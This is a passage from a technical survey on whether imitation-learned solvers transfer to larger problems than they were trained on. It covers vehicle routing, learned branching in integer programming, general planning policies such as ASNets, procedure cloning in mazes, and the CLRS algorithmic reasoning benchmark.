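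The case for continuing with RL is stronger for deliveries by vehicles of limited capacity. The expert there was HGS, a leading heuristic program, which solved the smaller training problems. ResizeCO imitated HGS on problems with 1,000 customers, then trained with RL on problems with 10,000. Its routes for 10,000 customers were on average 0.1% shorter than those HGS found in four hours per problem, and it took about 23 seconds per problem on a GPU. When HGS was stopped after about a minute, its routes were 0.8% longer than its four-hour routes. MaskCO, which had only imitated HGS on 1,000 customers, took about the same total time as ResizeCO, but its routes were 8% longer than HGS's four-hour routes. A learner that starts by imitating an expert can therefore outperform it on large problems, at least when the expert has limited time, but in this comparison it did so by learning from route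 lengths.

### Branch and bound

An integer program is the problem of finding the best values for a set of variables, some of which must be whole numbers, subject to linear inequalities. Suppose a van can carry 10 kg. Parcel A weighs 6 kg and earns €9, parcel B weighs 5 kg and earns €11, and parcel C weighs 5 kg and earns €7. Each parcel has a variable that is 1 if the van takes it and 0 if not.

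The usual exact method, branch and bound, first solves a relaxation, an easier version in which variables may be fractions. The best relaxed plan takes all of B and five sixths of A for €18.50, so no plan without fractions can earn more. Since A is fractional, the solver branches on it, creating one problem without A and one with it. Without A, the best plan takes B and C for €18 and has no fractions. With A, there is room for only four fifths of B, for a total of €17.80. No plan containing A can beat €18, which proves that B and C are the best choice, so the solver can stop.

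Larger problems have many fractional variables, and the solver must choose one to branch on at each node (each subproblem it examines). A good choice tightens the bounds quickly, so the solver can discard whole branches, while a bad one produces two subproblems nearly as hard as the original. Either way, the two subproblems together contain every valid plan, and the solver discards one only when its bound shows that it cannot contain a better plan than the best found so far. The choice of variable therefore affects how long the search takes but not the value of the final answer.

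Strong branching chooses branching variables well but takes a lot of computation. For each fractional variable, it solves the relaxations of both resulting subproblems and measures how much each bound would tighten. With 200 fractional variables, a single decision can require solving 400 relaxations. The usual score is the product of the two improvements, with a tiny positive number replacing any zero. If branching on x would tighten the bounds by 2 and 3, its score is 6. If branching on y would tighten them by 0 and 10, its score is close to zero, because one subproblem would be no easier to discard than before.

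Time limits strong branching differently from Concorde, which must solve the whole map before its tour can be used as a demonstration. Strong branching produces a usable demonstration at every node, so even on a large problem that it may never finish, it can still provide its choice of variable at some of the nodes.

### Copying strong branching

In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained a graph network to copy strong branching. Their graph has one node for each variable and one for each constraint, and connects each variable to the constraints it appears in. In the van example, the weight limit is connected to all three parcels. Information passes once from the variables to the constraints and once back, and then the network gives each candidate variable a probability.

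Gasse and colleagues trained their policy by plain behavioural cloning on 100,000 expert decisions. They considered reinforcement learning but expected it to take too long. A branching policy that starts by choosing at random creates very large search trees, so its first attempts are the slowest, and those are the ones it has most to learn from. Learning to construct travelling-salesman tours doesn't have this slow start, because a bad tour of 100 cities has as many stops as a good one.

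One of their four problem types was set covering. An example would be choosing the cheapest set of depots from 1,000 possible sites so that every district has one nearby. Training problems had 500 of these coverage requirements, and test problems had up to 2,000. The network worked inside SCIP, an open-source solver, with a limit of one hour per problem.

| Branching rule | 500 requirements | 1,000 requirements | 2,000 requirements |
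|---|---|---|---|
| Strong branching | 17 s, 17 nodes | 411 s, 171 nodes | No problem solved |
| SCIP's own rule | 9.0 s, 54 nodes | 60 s, 1,741 nodes | 1,677 s, 47,299 nodes |
| Graph network | 6.6 s, 134 nodes | 42 s, 1,450 nodes | 1,490 s, 29,981 nodes |

The copy never needed fewer nodes than its expert, but it chose so quickly that it was much faster overall. It also solved 70 of 100 runs with 2,000 requirements, five more than SCIP's own rule, which uses strong branching early on and then switches to estimates based on earlier branching results. However, the copy's advantage over that rule in solving time shrank from 27% at the training size to 11% at four times that size.

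On new problems of the training size, the network picked the variable with the highest strong-branching score in only 65.5% of decisions, although that variable was among its top five in 92.4%. These disagreements do little harm because the second-best variable is often almost as good, and the solver can make up for worse choices by searching a little longer. Many other policies would fail if they disagreed with their expert 35% of the time.

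Transfer depended on the type of problem. The network was also faster than SCIP's rule on larger combinatorial auctions, where a seller chooses among bids for bundles of goods, and on larger warehouse-location problems. It did much worse on the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest group of nodes in a graph with no two directly connected. Trained on graphs with 500 nodes, it solved 82 of 100 runs with 1,000 nodes and 29 with 1,500, while SCIP's rule solved 100 and 42.

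In early experiments, Gasse and colleagues noticed that performance dropped on "huge" problems, which were even larger than those in the main tests. Performance on these problems was good again when the network was trained on medium-sized ones. They expect every learned branching policy to have a size limit of this kind, which depends on the problem's structure and is hard to predict.

### A much simpler learner

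*ML4CO* (2021) reports that the graph network could still match the best methods if it was tuned well and trained on suitable data. It also describes later work that built a faster version of strong branching to produce demonstrations on large problems. However, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that the network was faster than SCIP's own rule only with a GPU. They therefore used the graph network for the first decision and a less compute-intensive model for the rest.

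Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026), in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, predict a variable's strong-branching score without a neural network. Their model is a weighted sum of measurements, such as the variable's value in the relaxation, and of the squares and products of these measurements. Training sets most of the weights to zero, leaving about 1,300 to 2,000, compared with 64,000 parameters in the graph network.

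The next table gives average solving times for the largest problems, with the number of solved runs out of 100 in brackets. The graph network and one version of the simple model were trained on small problems. The other version of the simple model was trained on problems of the same size as the test problems.

| Type of problem | SCIP's own rule | Simple model, small training problems | Simple model, large training problems | Graph network with GPU |
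|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 1,281 s (65) | 1,196 s (69) | 1,205 s (67) | 1,515 s (63) |
| Combinatorial auctions | 137 s (100) | 110 s (100) | 103 s (100) | 120 s (100) |
| Warehouse location | 633 s (95) | 589 s (95) | 561 s (95) | 640 s (95) |
| Independent set | 1,173 s (41) | 974 s (34) | 500 s (40) | 1,818 s (20) |

For three of the four problem types, the model trained on small problems solved large ones about as well as the model trained on large problems did. The exception is again the independent set problem, where training on large problems nearly halved the average time. The comparison slightly favours transfer, because the model trained on small problems had ten times as much data.

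The graph network has largely lost its lead over SCIP's own rule. It was ahead only on the auctions, and without a GPU it was slower on all four types. The newer version of SCIP and different hardware may account for some of the change since 2019. The graph network still agreed with strong branching more often than the simple model did (62.4% against 57.8% for set covering), but copying the expert more closely did not make it the faster solver. Gasse and colleagues had found the same trade-off with larger networks, which made slightly better choices but took enough extra time over each one to outweigh the gain.

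Training on large problems needed only individual decisions from the expert, so Bayramoğlu and colleagues could collect enough data from five or six large problems of each type, except warehouse location, which took 27. When an expert can label individual decisions at the target size, there is much less need to rely on transfer.

Both studies also show that a test at the training size can miss most of a design choice's effect on larger problems. When Bayramoğlu and colleagues left out the squares and products, the time for small set-covering problems rose only from 3.7 to 3.8 seconds. On the largest ones, it rose from 1,196 to 1,915 seconds, and the number of solved runs fell from 69 to 45. Gasse and colleagues found that averaging information in the graph network instead of adding it up made no difference to the number of nodes on small problems, but increased it by about 10% on the largest.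 Joshi and colleagues found the reverse for tours, where adding up was the worst choice. However, they used a different type of graph, and Gasse and colleagues also rescaled the sums, so neither result gives a general rule for building networks that work at larger sizes.

### What the guarantee covers

The solver's guarantee holds only if it finishes. Bad branching can make the search tree grow exponentially, and Bayramoğlu and colleagues cite a finding that naive rules can increase solving times more than eightfold. On the largest independent set problems, 80 of 100 runs with the graph network had no proof of optimality after an hour. A solver that hasn't finished can usually still report its best solution so far and a bound on how far it may be from the optimum, such as 2%, so the user can see that the policy has failed and switch to another rule.

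A learned tour comes with no such warning. BQ-NCO produces a valid tour of 10,000 cities that is 24% too long, but one has to run another program to discover this. LKH-3 would find a better tour, and a method that calculates a lower bound would show how much room for improvement remains.

Other kinds of solver can also limit the effect of a learner's mistakes. Oshin, Ghosh and Theodorou (2026), in *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers*, trained a small network to adjust the settings of a solver that improves its answer over many iterations until the remaining error is below a chosen limit. The network learned to reduce the error quickly, not to copy an expert. Without retraining, it made the solver two to five times as fast on problems up to ten times larger than those in training. If the settings are poor for a larger problem, the solver may take longer or fail to reach the limit,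 but the error it measures will show this.

The protection depends on which decisions the learner makes. Gawas and colleagues describe systems in which a network predicts some of the numbers in an optimisation problem, such as future demand, and a solver then finds the best plan for the predicted problem. The solver can prove that the plan is optimal for those numbers, but not that the numbers are right. If the network underestimates demand, the plan may be costly or impossible to carry out.

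## Classical planning problems

Researchers built each of the routing and branching networks for one kind of problem. In automated planning, one language describes many kinds of problem, from stacking blocks to delivering parcels, so researchers can try the same network design on all of them. Classical planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, assuming that the planner knows the whole situation and that every action has a predictable effect.

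A description in this language has two parts. The domain lists the types of fact that can be true and the types of action. Each action type has a precondition, which must hold before the action, and an effect, which makes some facts true and others false. The problem then adds particular objects, a starting situation and a goal. In the Blocksworld domain, a gripper moves blocks one at a time between towers on a table. One of its action types is:

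unstack(x, y): requires that x is on y, that nothing is on x and that the gripper is empty. Afterwards the gripper holds x, and nothing is on y.

Here x and y stand for any two blocks, so the domain does not fix the number of blocks. With three blocks, this type gives 6 possible actions, and with 50 it gives 2,450. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions for one problem. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) explains that a general policy instead chooses each action based on the current situation and the goal, so it can apply to every problem in the domain.

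### A rule for any number of blocks

Suppose the goal states what every block should stand on. Call a block "in place" if it stands where it should and every block beneath it is also in place. The following rule solves every Blocksworld problem:

1. If a block that is not in place stands on another block and has nothing on top of it, move it to the table.
2. If there is no such block, take a block whose intended support is in place and put it there.

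*Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) proves that a policy solves a collection of problems exactly when it is closed, safe and acyclic. A closed policy offers an action in every unfinished situation it leads to, a safe one never leads to a dead end, and an acyclic one never returns to an earlier situation. The rule has all three properties. It is closed because, by the time step 2 applies, every block that is not in place stands alone on the table, and the lowest block missing from any goal tower can go straight onto its support. It is safe because the gripper can undo any move, and acyclic because no block moves more than twice.

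The plans are not always the shortest. If block A belongs on C, and C is free, the rule may still put A on the table first. This is easy to fix by moving blocks straight to their final positions where possible, but other cases are harder. Suppose A stands on B and belongs on D, while C stands on D and belongs on B. Each block is in the other's way, so one of them must go to the table first. A large problem can contain many overlapping deadlocks like this, and moving one well-chosen block may resolve several. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) concludes that Blocksworld has general policies, but no optimal one that runs in reasonable time.

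The rule is short but not local, because whether a block is in place depends on every block beneath it, however tall the tower.

### Action Schema Networks

Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues (2017), in *Action Schema Networks*, presented a network, the ASNet, that can learn general policies from a planner. It has a small unit for every possible action and every possible fact in a problem. Layers of action units alternate with layers of fact units, and an action unit is connected only to the facts in that action's precondition or effect. For an action a of type s, the unit computes

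φ_a = f(W_s · u_a + b_s),

where u_a is the list of numbers from the connected facts, W_s and b_s are learned weights, and f is a fixed function. The weights differ between layers and between action types, but not between blocks. All 2,450 unstack actions in a 50-block problem therefore use the same weights as the six in a three-block problem. A fact can be connected to any number of actions, so its unit keeps only the largest values it receives from each type. The last layer gives a probability to every action whose precondition holds.

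The teacher is a conventional planner that can solve small problems quickly. As in DAgger, the learner acts in these problems and the teacher plans from each situation the learner reaches. When the teacher rates several actions as equally good, training treats them all as correct, so the network does not have to copy arbitrary choices between them. Toyer and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it was too inefficient.

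Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues (2019), in *ASNets*, tested an improved version on seven domains, with at most two hours of training for each. Three are classical:

- Blocksworld.
- Matching Blocksworld has two grippers, and using the wrong one damages a block so that nothing can stand on it.
- In Gold Miner, an agent clears rock with a laser but needs a bomb for the last piece, because the laser would destroy the gold.

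The other four involve chance:

- In CosaNostra Pizza, a driver who does not pay the toll booths on the way to a customer risks having the car crushed on the way back.
- In Triangle Tireworld, every move has a 50% chance of causing a flat tyre, and only some places have spares.
- In Probabilistic Blocksworld, the gripper sometimes drops a block.
- In Exploding Blocksworld, a block may destroy whatever it lands on.

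The table shows how many test problems each method solved. When a result depends on chance, the problem counts as the fraction of 30 runs that reached the goal.

| Domain | Training problems | Test problems | ASNet | Best conventional planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 8–10 blocks | 35 or 50 blocks | 30 of 30 | 18 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 5–9 blocks | 15–60 blocks | 26 of 30 | 11 |
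| Gold Miner | 4×4 to 6×6 cells | 7×7 to 19×19 cells | 19 of 21 | 10 |
| CosaNostra Pizza | 1–5 toll booths | 6–50 toll booths | 17 of 17 | 6.7 |
| Triangle Tireworld | 6–28 places | 45–861 places | 17 of 17 | 4.6 |
| Probabilistic Blocksworld | 5–9 blocks | 15–40 blocks | 30 of 30 | 9.1 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5–9 blocks | 11–20 blocks | 5.5 of 30 | 4.8 |

The conventional planners had three hours per problem. In the first three domains, the best of them was LAMA, a leading planner that looks for good plans rather than optimal ones. In all the domains with chance except Triangle Tireworld, the best was the expert that the ASNet had learned from, so the ASNet solved many problems that the expert could not solve in the time allowed. Scores in Exploding Blocksworld were low partly because of dead ends that no policy can avoid.

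Some of these domains favour the learner. CosaNostra Pizza and Triangle Tireworld were designed to be difficult for planners that ignore chance, but one simple trick solves each of them at any size. In Blocksworld, the two-step rule above would also have solved all 30 problems. In the 2017 tests with a gripper that drops blocks, the cost of the ASNet's plans was typically between that of this rule and that of the version that moves blocks straight to their final positions where possible. The network had thus learned to do about as well as a known simple rule without being given it. On five of the 50-block problems, its plans were also much shorter than LAMA's, with 134 to 164 actions compared with 200 to 286.

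For Triangle Tireworld, one can check why the policy transfers. Toyer and colleagues trained a version with only eight nonzero weights and could read it as a rule: move to a place that has a spare tyre and is next to another place with one. This keeps the vehicle on the outer edge of the triangle, where there are always spares. The rule needs information only about places up to two moves away, so it works on a triangle of any size.

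The design failed in four other domains. In Parking and Thoughtful, a version of solitaire, the networks became too large to run. An action type that takes k objects can produce about nᵏ actions in a problem with n objects, and some Parking problems had more than 250,000 actions. In the n-Puzzle, where numbered tiles slide around a frame, the network solved its small training problems but not larger ones, although fast general methods for solving the puzzle exist. In Sokoban, training did not produce a reliable policy.

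### Copying a planner in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes around a room to reach goal squares. It cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and Toyer and colleagues think a fast policy for all Sokoban puzzles is unlikely to exist. They could train on only 10 to 20 puzzles within their two-hour limit.

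In *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues (2017) used far more data and much easier puzzles, with one or two boxes on 9-by-9 grids. A conventional planner called FF solved 9,000 layouts from five starting positions each, and a 14-layer image network learned to copy its actions. They created extra examples by treating any later situation in a demonstration as a goal for an earlier one.

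On new puzzles of the training size, the policy solved 97% of those with one box and 87% of those with two. It failed mostly by getting stuck in loops. The network had also learned to predict how many steps remained, and on larger grids Groshev and colleagues mainly tested this prediction. A search program used it to decide which situations to examine first. The program found nearly optimal plans while examining about a tenth as many situations as it did with conventional estimates. They therefore showed transfer more for an estimate that guides a search than for a policy that acts without one.

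These puzzles were not too large for the expert either. With one box on a 9-by-9 grid, there are at most 81 × 80 = 6,480 arrangements of agent and box, few enough for a computer to check them all. LAMA found an optimal solution to every puzzle in the comparison within five minutes.

Groshev and colleagues also proposed a way to go beyond an expert's limit, called leapfrogging. A planner solves small problems, and a network learns from the solutions. The network then guides a search on somewhat larger problems, the solutions become new training data, and the process repeats. They tried this on round trips, starting with four cities and going up to 11. The results were almost as good as when the network was retrained on a solver's optimal tours at every size. The method needs the expert only at the smallest size, so it suits an expert that works only on small problems. But errors could build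 up over many rounds, which would be hard to see in tests that stop at 11 cities.

### When information cannot travel far enough

An ASNet has a fixed number of layers, and each pair of layers carries information only one step along a chain of related actions and facts. Toyer and colleagues constructed a domain in which this makes transfer impossible. A robot starts where two one-way paths of K places begin, and its goal is the last place on one of them. It can't turn back, so its only choice is the first move.

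The network's input marks the goal at the last place of the correct chain. To affect the first move, this information has to travel back through K fact layers. If the network has fewer, its last layer receives the same input for both possible first moves, whichever chain contains the goal. Toyer and colleagues trained networks with one to four fact layers on chains of one to five places, then tested them on the same problems. When the chain was no longer than its number of fact layers, every network succeeded in all 30 runs. When the chain was longer, every network succeeded in 14 of 30, which is about chance.

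More demonstrations would not have helped, since the networks failed even on problems from their own training set. The network's input contains the full situation, unlike in the imitation gap, but the information that matters cannot reach the output. A network with 20 fact layers would handle chains of 20 places but fail at 21.

To get round this limit, Toyer and colleagues gave the network information about landmarks, which are sets of actions such that every plan must include at least one action from each set. A conventional program finds them in a simplified version of the problem in which no action makes a fact false. The network also received a count of how often it had already taken each action, which helps it break out of loops. With both inputs removed, the number of solved problems fell from 19 to 0 in Gold Miner, from 26 to 7 in Matching Blocksworld and from 17 to 7 in CosaNostra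 Pizza. Triangle Tireworld, where local information is enough, was unaffected.

Some of the transfer therefore depends on a program that processes the whole problem, as with the distances in MAPF-GPT's input. But the landmarks alone are not enough, since a simple search using the same landmark calculation solved only two of the 30 Blocksworld problems.

Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of failure. In randomly generated Blocksworld problems, few blocks start out on the right block, so a tower that needs rebuilding nearly always has a misplaced block near the top. A network that can consider only the top few blocks will therefore usually act correctly. To test for the failure, Toyer and colleagues ran ASNets on 18,300 problems with 18 to 50 blocks, many with a fixed number of towers. Some networks trained in the original way failed on a small proportion of these, getting stuck in loops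 when the top blocks of every tower were correctly stacked but blocks further down were not. A network trained for six hours on 50 problems, instead of two hours on 25, solved all 18,300, although its training problems had only eight to ten blocks.

Sampling actions according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, can also break a loop. In Gold Miner, sampling sometimes solved the two problems on which the other method had failed. In Matching Blocksworld, where a wrong action can lead to a dead end, sampling often failed on problems that the other method solved.

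### Distinctions that more layers cannot supply

In other domains, adding layers doesn't help. Suppose two cities each have a depot and a shop, with one parcel in each depot. Vans can deliver only within a city, and planes carry parcels between cities. In one problem, each parcel is for the shop in its own city, while in another, each is for the shop in the other city.

In both problems, each parcel is in a depot and bound for a shop, each depot is in a city with one shop, and each shop is due to receive one parcel. The neighbourhoods are identical at any distance, so a standard graph network computes the same output for both problems. No set of demonstrations can teach it to treat them differently, even though one requires vans and the other a plane.

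Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, explain that graph networks can express only properties that can be written in logic with two variables and counting phrases such as "at least three". Stating that a parcel's depot and its shop are in the same city takes a third variable, because the formula must refer to the parcel, a place and the city at the same time. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021) tested the theory by training a network on the optimal costs of sample situations. As predicted, the network learned general optimal policies in domains where two variables are enough, but not in those that need three.

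One remedy is to calculate the missing facts in advance and add them to the input. In the parcel example, one such fact could be that a parcel is already in its destination city. By adding facts like this, Ståhlberg and colleagues solved domains that such networks previously couldn't. But someone has to work out which facts are missing, and demonstrations alone don't supply them.

### Optimal teachers and regular ones

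For transfer to larger problems, a longer plan that follows a regular rule may be a better example than an optimal plan. In a Blocksworld problem with many overlapping knots, an optimal planner's choice of which block to put on the table can depend on the arrangement of all the towers. Two situations that look nearly the same may therefore require different choices, with no short rule to explain them. The two-step rule moves more blocks, but the same short explanation covers every move at any problem size.

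In reinforcement learning, Ståhlberg and colleagues found that methods designed to find optimal policies did not always produce policies that generalised. They attribute this to the conflict between optimality and generality in domains where optimal planning is NP-hard. They trained their own policies without an expert and did not require them to be optimal, which allowed the study to include more domains.

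The evidence from imitation is weaker. In the 2017 experiments, an optimal teacher could not solve all the training problems for Probabilistic Blocksworld in time, so the network learned no usable policy from it. With a faster teacher that was not always optimal, the network learned a policy that solved every test problem. This advantage came from computing time and is not evidence about regularity. In the 2019 experiments, both teachers were fast enough. The faster teacher's plans cost 1% to 2% more in two of the domains, and the policies copied from it also cost slightly more. In Exploding Blocksworld, the policy copied from the optimal teacher scored 7.8 and the one copied from the faster teacher scored 5.5, but other training settings sometimes reversed the order.

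All these teachers were search programs, and none followed a fixed rule like the one for Blocksworld. A direct test would train the same network once on optimal plans and once on the rule's plans, then compare the two on large problems. The training problems would need enough knots for the two kinds of plan to differ noticeably, and problems with five to nine blocks may not have enough.

Computing time often determines which planner can serve as the expert. *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning* (2025) reports that Scorpion, an optimal planner, could not solve most of the training problems in two domains, one of them a version of Blocksworld with many irrelevant blocks, so the researchers instead used the first plan that LAMA found.

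### Learned methods and strong planners since 2025

Much recent work uses a learned model, such as a network, as a heuristic, an estimate that guides a search. As in branch and bound, bad guidance then usually only slows the search. The important comparison is still with LAMA, which *Leveraging Action Relational Structures* uses as a baseline along with WL-GOOSE. The paper describes WL-GOOSE as clearly better than other learning-based planners on the problems of a 2023 planning competition.

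Learning does not guarantee an advantage over such a planner. *Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) learned landmarks from earlier plans in a form that applies to new problems in the same domain. On ten delivery problems, a search with these landmarks examined more situations than LAMA and often found slightly longer plans. LAMA had an advantage in plan length because it could keep improving its plan for 30 minutes, while the other program stopped at its first. LAMA is also highly optimised, whereas the learned landmarks ran in a basic search program. But LAMA's plan was shorter even on a problem that was very difficult for it to solve.

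*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) makes the most ambitious recent claim for policies that act without search. It reports that its method can produce "nearly-perfect general policies" that need neither search nor a heuristic. How serious the remaining failures are depends on the domain. If a policy occasionally loops in Blocksworld, a program can detect the repetition and hand the problem to a planner. In Sokoban, the policy may already have pushed a box into a corner that isn't a goal, which can leave the problem unsolvable even for a planner.

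## Mazes and algorithms: copying the expert's working as well as its answers

Before a search program chooses an action, it produces intermediate results, such as a record of the places it has already reached. Most of the learners described so far are not given these results. A learner that copied them too might learn the expert's method as well as its answers, and many search methods work on a map of any size. But the learner would also have to get many more predictions right before each action.

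### Recording a search

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, call this approach procedure cloning. Their simplest expert is breadth-first search, which finds a shortest path through a maze by spreading out from the agent one cell at a time until it reaches the goal. It records which move led into each cell, then traces these moves back from the goal to find the first move of the path.

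Suppose the agent is in cell A, with a dead end L to its left and cell B to its right. Cell C is to the right of B, and the goal G is above B. The search produces this record:

| State | What the search adds |
|---|---|
| x₀ | Nothing yet: only the walls, the agent and the goal |
| x₁ | L, reached by moving left, and B, reached by moving right |
| x₂ | C, reached by moving right, and G, reached by moving up |
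| x₃ | The path back from G to B |
| x₄ | The path back from B to A, which starts with "right" |

The expert then moves right. Behavioural cloning learns only from the map and this action. Procedure cloning learns to predict each state of the record from the one before, and the action from the last state. If s is the map, x₀ to x_L the states of the record and a the action, training maximises

p(a, x | s) = p(x₀ | s) · p(x₁ | x₀) · … · p(x_L | x_{L−1}) · p(a | x_L).

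This is the same as minimising the sum of −ln p over all the factors. In the example, x₀ is just the map, which leaves four steps and the action. If the learner gives each of these five a probability of 0.9, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9⁵, about 59%, and the penalty is 0.53. Behavioural cloning has only one term, −ln p(a | s). When a record does not contain everything that the next step depends on, Yang and colleagues use a more general version in which each state can depend on all the earlier ones.

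When the learner is in use, it receives only the map. It generates the record itself, one state at a time, until it has traced a path back to the agent, and then it moves.

The argument for transfer is that each step is simple. As the search spreads, a free cell gets a mark if one of its four neighbours has one. This rule is the same in a maze of any size, so a larger maze just takes more repetitions. Plain cloning, by contrast, has to get from the map to the action in a single pass through the network.

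### Tests on unseen mazes

Yang and colleagues trained learners on 5, 10, 20 or 40 randomly generated mazes and tested them on 10 others. On mazes of 32 by 32 cells, plain cloning succeeded close to 100% of the time on its training mazes but never on new ones, so it had memorised the layouts. They report that procedure cloning succeeded on new mazes 100% of the time.

Another learner received the same search records but predicted both the record and the action from the map, without basing the action on the predicted record. This helped on 16 by 16 mazes but not on the larger ones, which suggests that the learner has to use the record to compute its action, not just learn to predict it. A network with a built-in planning module also failed on new mazes. Yang and colleagues think it needed more data, since its developers had trained it on 5,000 mazes.

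Yang and colleagues report each maze size separately, with training and test mazes of the same size, so they have no results for mazes larger than those used in training. Their network applies the same weights at every position and turns one grid into another, so it could in principle run on a larger maze unchanged. However, the program allowed it only 100 predicted steps before choosing a random move, and a search in a larger maze might need more. Their closest test of this kind of transfer changed the layout, from mazes with winding tunnels to maps with solid blocks or no inner walls. Procedure cloning again did much better than the alternatives.

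The expert could also have solved the test mazes. Yang and colleagues point out that search needs an annotated map, which may be expensive to obtain, but the learner's input already marked every wall, the agent and the goal. Breadth-first search could have used that input to find a path through 1,024 cells almost instantly. These tests therefore support generalisation to new layouts, but give little evidence about transfer to settings where the expert cannot operate.

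### Experts that lack information or perform badly

In two further tests, the expert is closer to one that works only in restricted settings. In the first, two simulated robot arms sweep a pile of particles into two bowls. The expert is a script that uses the exact positions of objects, while the learner gets only a camera image and the positions of the arms. Procedure cloning first predicts the script's target coordinates, either the centre of the pile or a bowl, and then predicts the movement.

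With 1,000 demonstrations, procedure cloning got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best earlier method. Both figures are each learner's best result at any point in training, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The expert cannot operate here because it lacks information, but the task is no larger than in training. Unlike the list of future callers in the clinic, the missing information is largely visible in the image, so the learner can work it out.

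The second test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games on 10-by-10 grids. The expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations in a simulator and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. It ran 500 simulations for every move. Recording the whole search would have been unwieldy, so Yang and colleagues had the learner copy only the resulting plan, which consisted of the planned moves and a picture of the game about 15 steps ahead. The learner first predicts this picture, then the moves in reverse order, ending with the one to make now.

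All the demonstrations came from games with no randomness. In one set of tests, the game ignored the player's choice 10% of the time and repeated the previous action. In another, available for three of the games, the difficulty rose during play. Yang and colleagues report that procedure cloning did best in every game and setting.

In the games with repeated actions, the expert could run but played badly, and the learner outperformed it. Yang and colleagues say that the expert's search struggled "without extensive tuning", so a better-tuned expert might have done well. They also claim that the learner outperforms the expert as difficulty rises, but they plot the expert's score only for repeated actions.

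### What ordinary imitation learns from a maze

In *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) present Labyrinth, a benchmark that tests plain imitation more strictly. They designed it because common tests barely distinguish learning from memorising. In MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill, they recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it unchanged from 100 other starting positions. Its average score was −104.9, above the −110 threshold for solving the task.

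Labyrinth generates mazes and ensures that none appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The best action in every position is known, so researchers can check each decision. In the main test, the mazes were 5 by 5 tiles, and the agent always started in the lower left corner with the goal in the upper right. Six imitation methods, including behavioural cloning and DAgger, learned from shortest paths through 100 mazes. Their success rates ranged from 4% to 75% on these mazes, but none exceeded 5% on 100 new ones.

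Part of the problem was insufficient training. Behavioural cloning's success rate on new mazes rose from 2% to 34% when it trained ten times as long, and to 53% with a larger image network. It solved all its training mazes in both cases. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that it had learned to recognise useful image features but still had not learned to navigate.

In another test, the walls stayed the same. When only the start moved, success rates were about as high as in training, up to 80%. When the goal moved too, every method scored 0%. The goal had been in the same corner in every demonstration, so the methods could succeed in training without taking its position into account. This failure came from overfitting to the expert, not from a change in maze size.

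Gavenski and Rodrigues trained a separate behavioural cloning policy for each maze size. The policies succeeded on 66% of new mazes with 3 by 3 tiles, 37% with 4 by 4 and 2% with 5 by 5. This decline shows that larger mazes are harder to learn, but it does not measure how well a policy trained on small mazes transfers to large ones. None of the six methods in the benchmark copied the expert's working. Procedure cloning would be an obvious candidate to add, since it did well with ten training mazes in tests by Yang and colleagues.

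### Textbook algorithms as experts

Researchers in a neighbouring field, neural algorithmic reasoning, have directly tested whether imitation transfers to larger inputs. They train networks to imitate textbook algorithms, such as those for sorting a list. Most of these algorithms are already fast on inputs of any size, so the networks aren't needed in practice. But the correct answer and working are available at every size, which makes it easy to measure how well the networks do on larger inputs.

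The standard collection is CLRS-30, which Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. It contains 30 algorithms for tasks such as sorting, finding shortest paths and matching strings. For each input, the data include the output and a series of "hints", which describe the state of the algorithm after each step. Insertion sort, for instance, takes the items of a list in turn and moves each to its place among those already sorted. For the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints describe these states:

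- 2, 5, 4, 3, 1
- 2, 4, 5, 3, 1
- 2, 3, 4, 5, 1
- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

The network's central part, the processor, runs once for every step of the algorithm, with the same weights each time. Training minimises the error in the final output plus the errors in all the hints. In use, each step starts from the hints the network predicted at the previous step. To prepare the network for this, the program supplies the correct hints only half the time during training.

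Veličković and colleagues trained five types of network on inputs with 16 items and tested them on inputs with 64. The type that did best on new 16-item inputs scored over 90% on nearly every algorithm, but its average fell to 45% on 64-item inputs. On these larger inputs, the five types averaged between 39% and 51%, and none scored above 4% on string matching. So hints and a repeated step were not enough for reliable transfer, even to inputs only four times as large.

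Some of the loss on larger graphs comes from their nodes having more neighbours. This happens in CLRS-30, as in the experiments by Yehudai and colleagues, because the probability of an edge between any two nodes is fixed. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) separates this effect from that of size by testing graphs in which every node has the same number of neighbours as in training. The increase in size reduced performance on depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, more than the extra neighbours did. The reverse was true for algorithms that find the cheapest network joining all nodes.

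### Do the networks follow the working?

A network may receive the expert's working in training and still not use it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained a standard CLRS network on insertion sort and recorded its output error separately from its error on the hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate steps. The output error fell quickly, while the hint error hardly fell.

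They also checked when the network reached the answer, by using its output layer to read off a list from its internal values after each step. This list was in the right order after four steps for half of the 64 test lists, and after ten steps for 52 of the 64. Real insertion sort never finished before step 14 on these lists. The network had learned another way to sort and largely did not follow the method in its training data.

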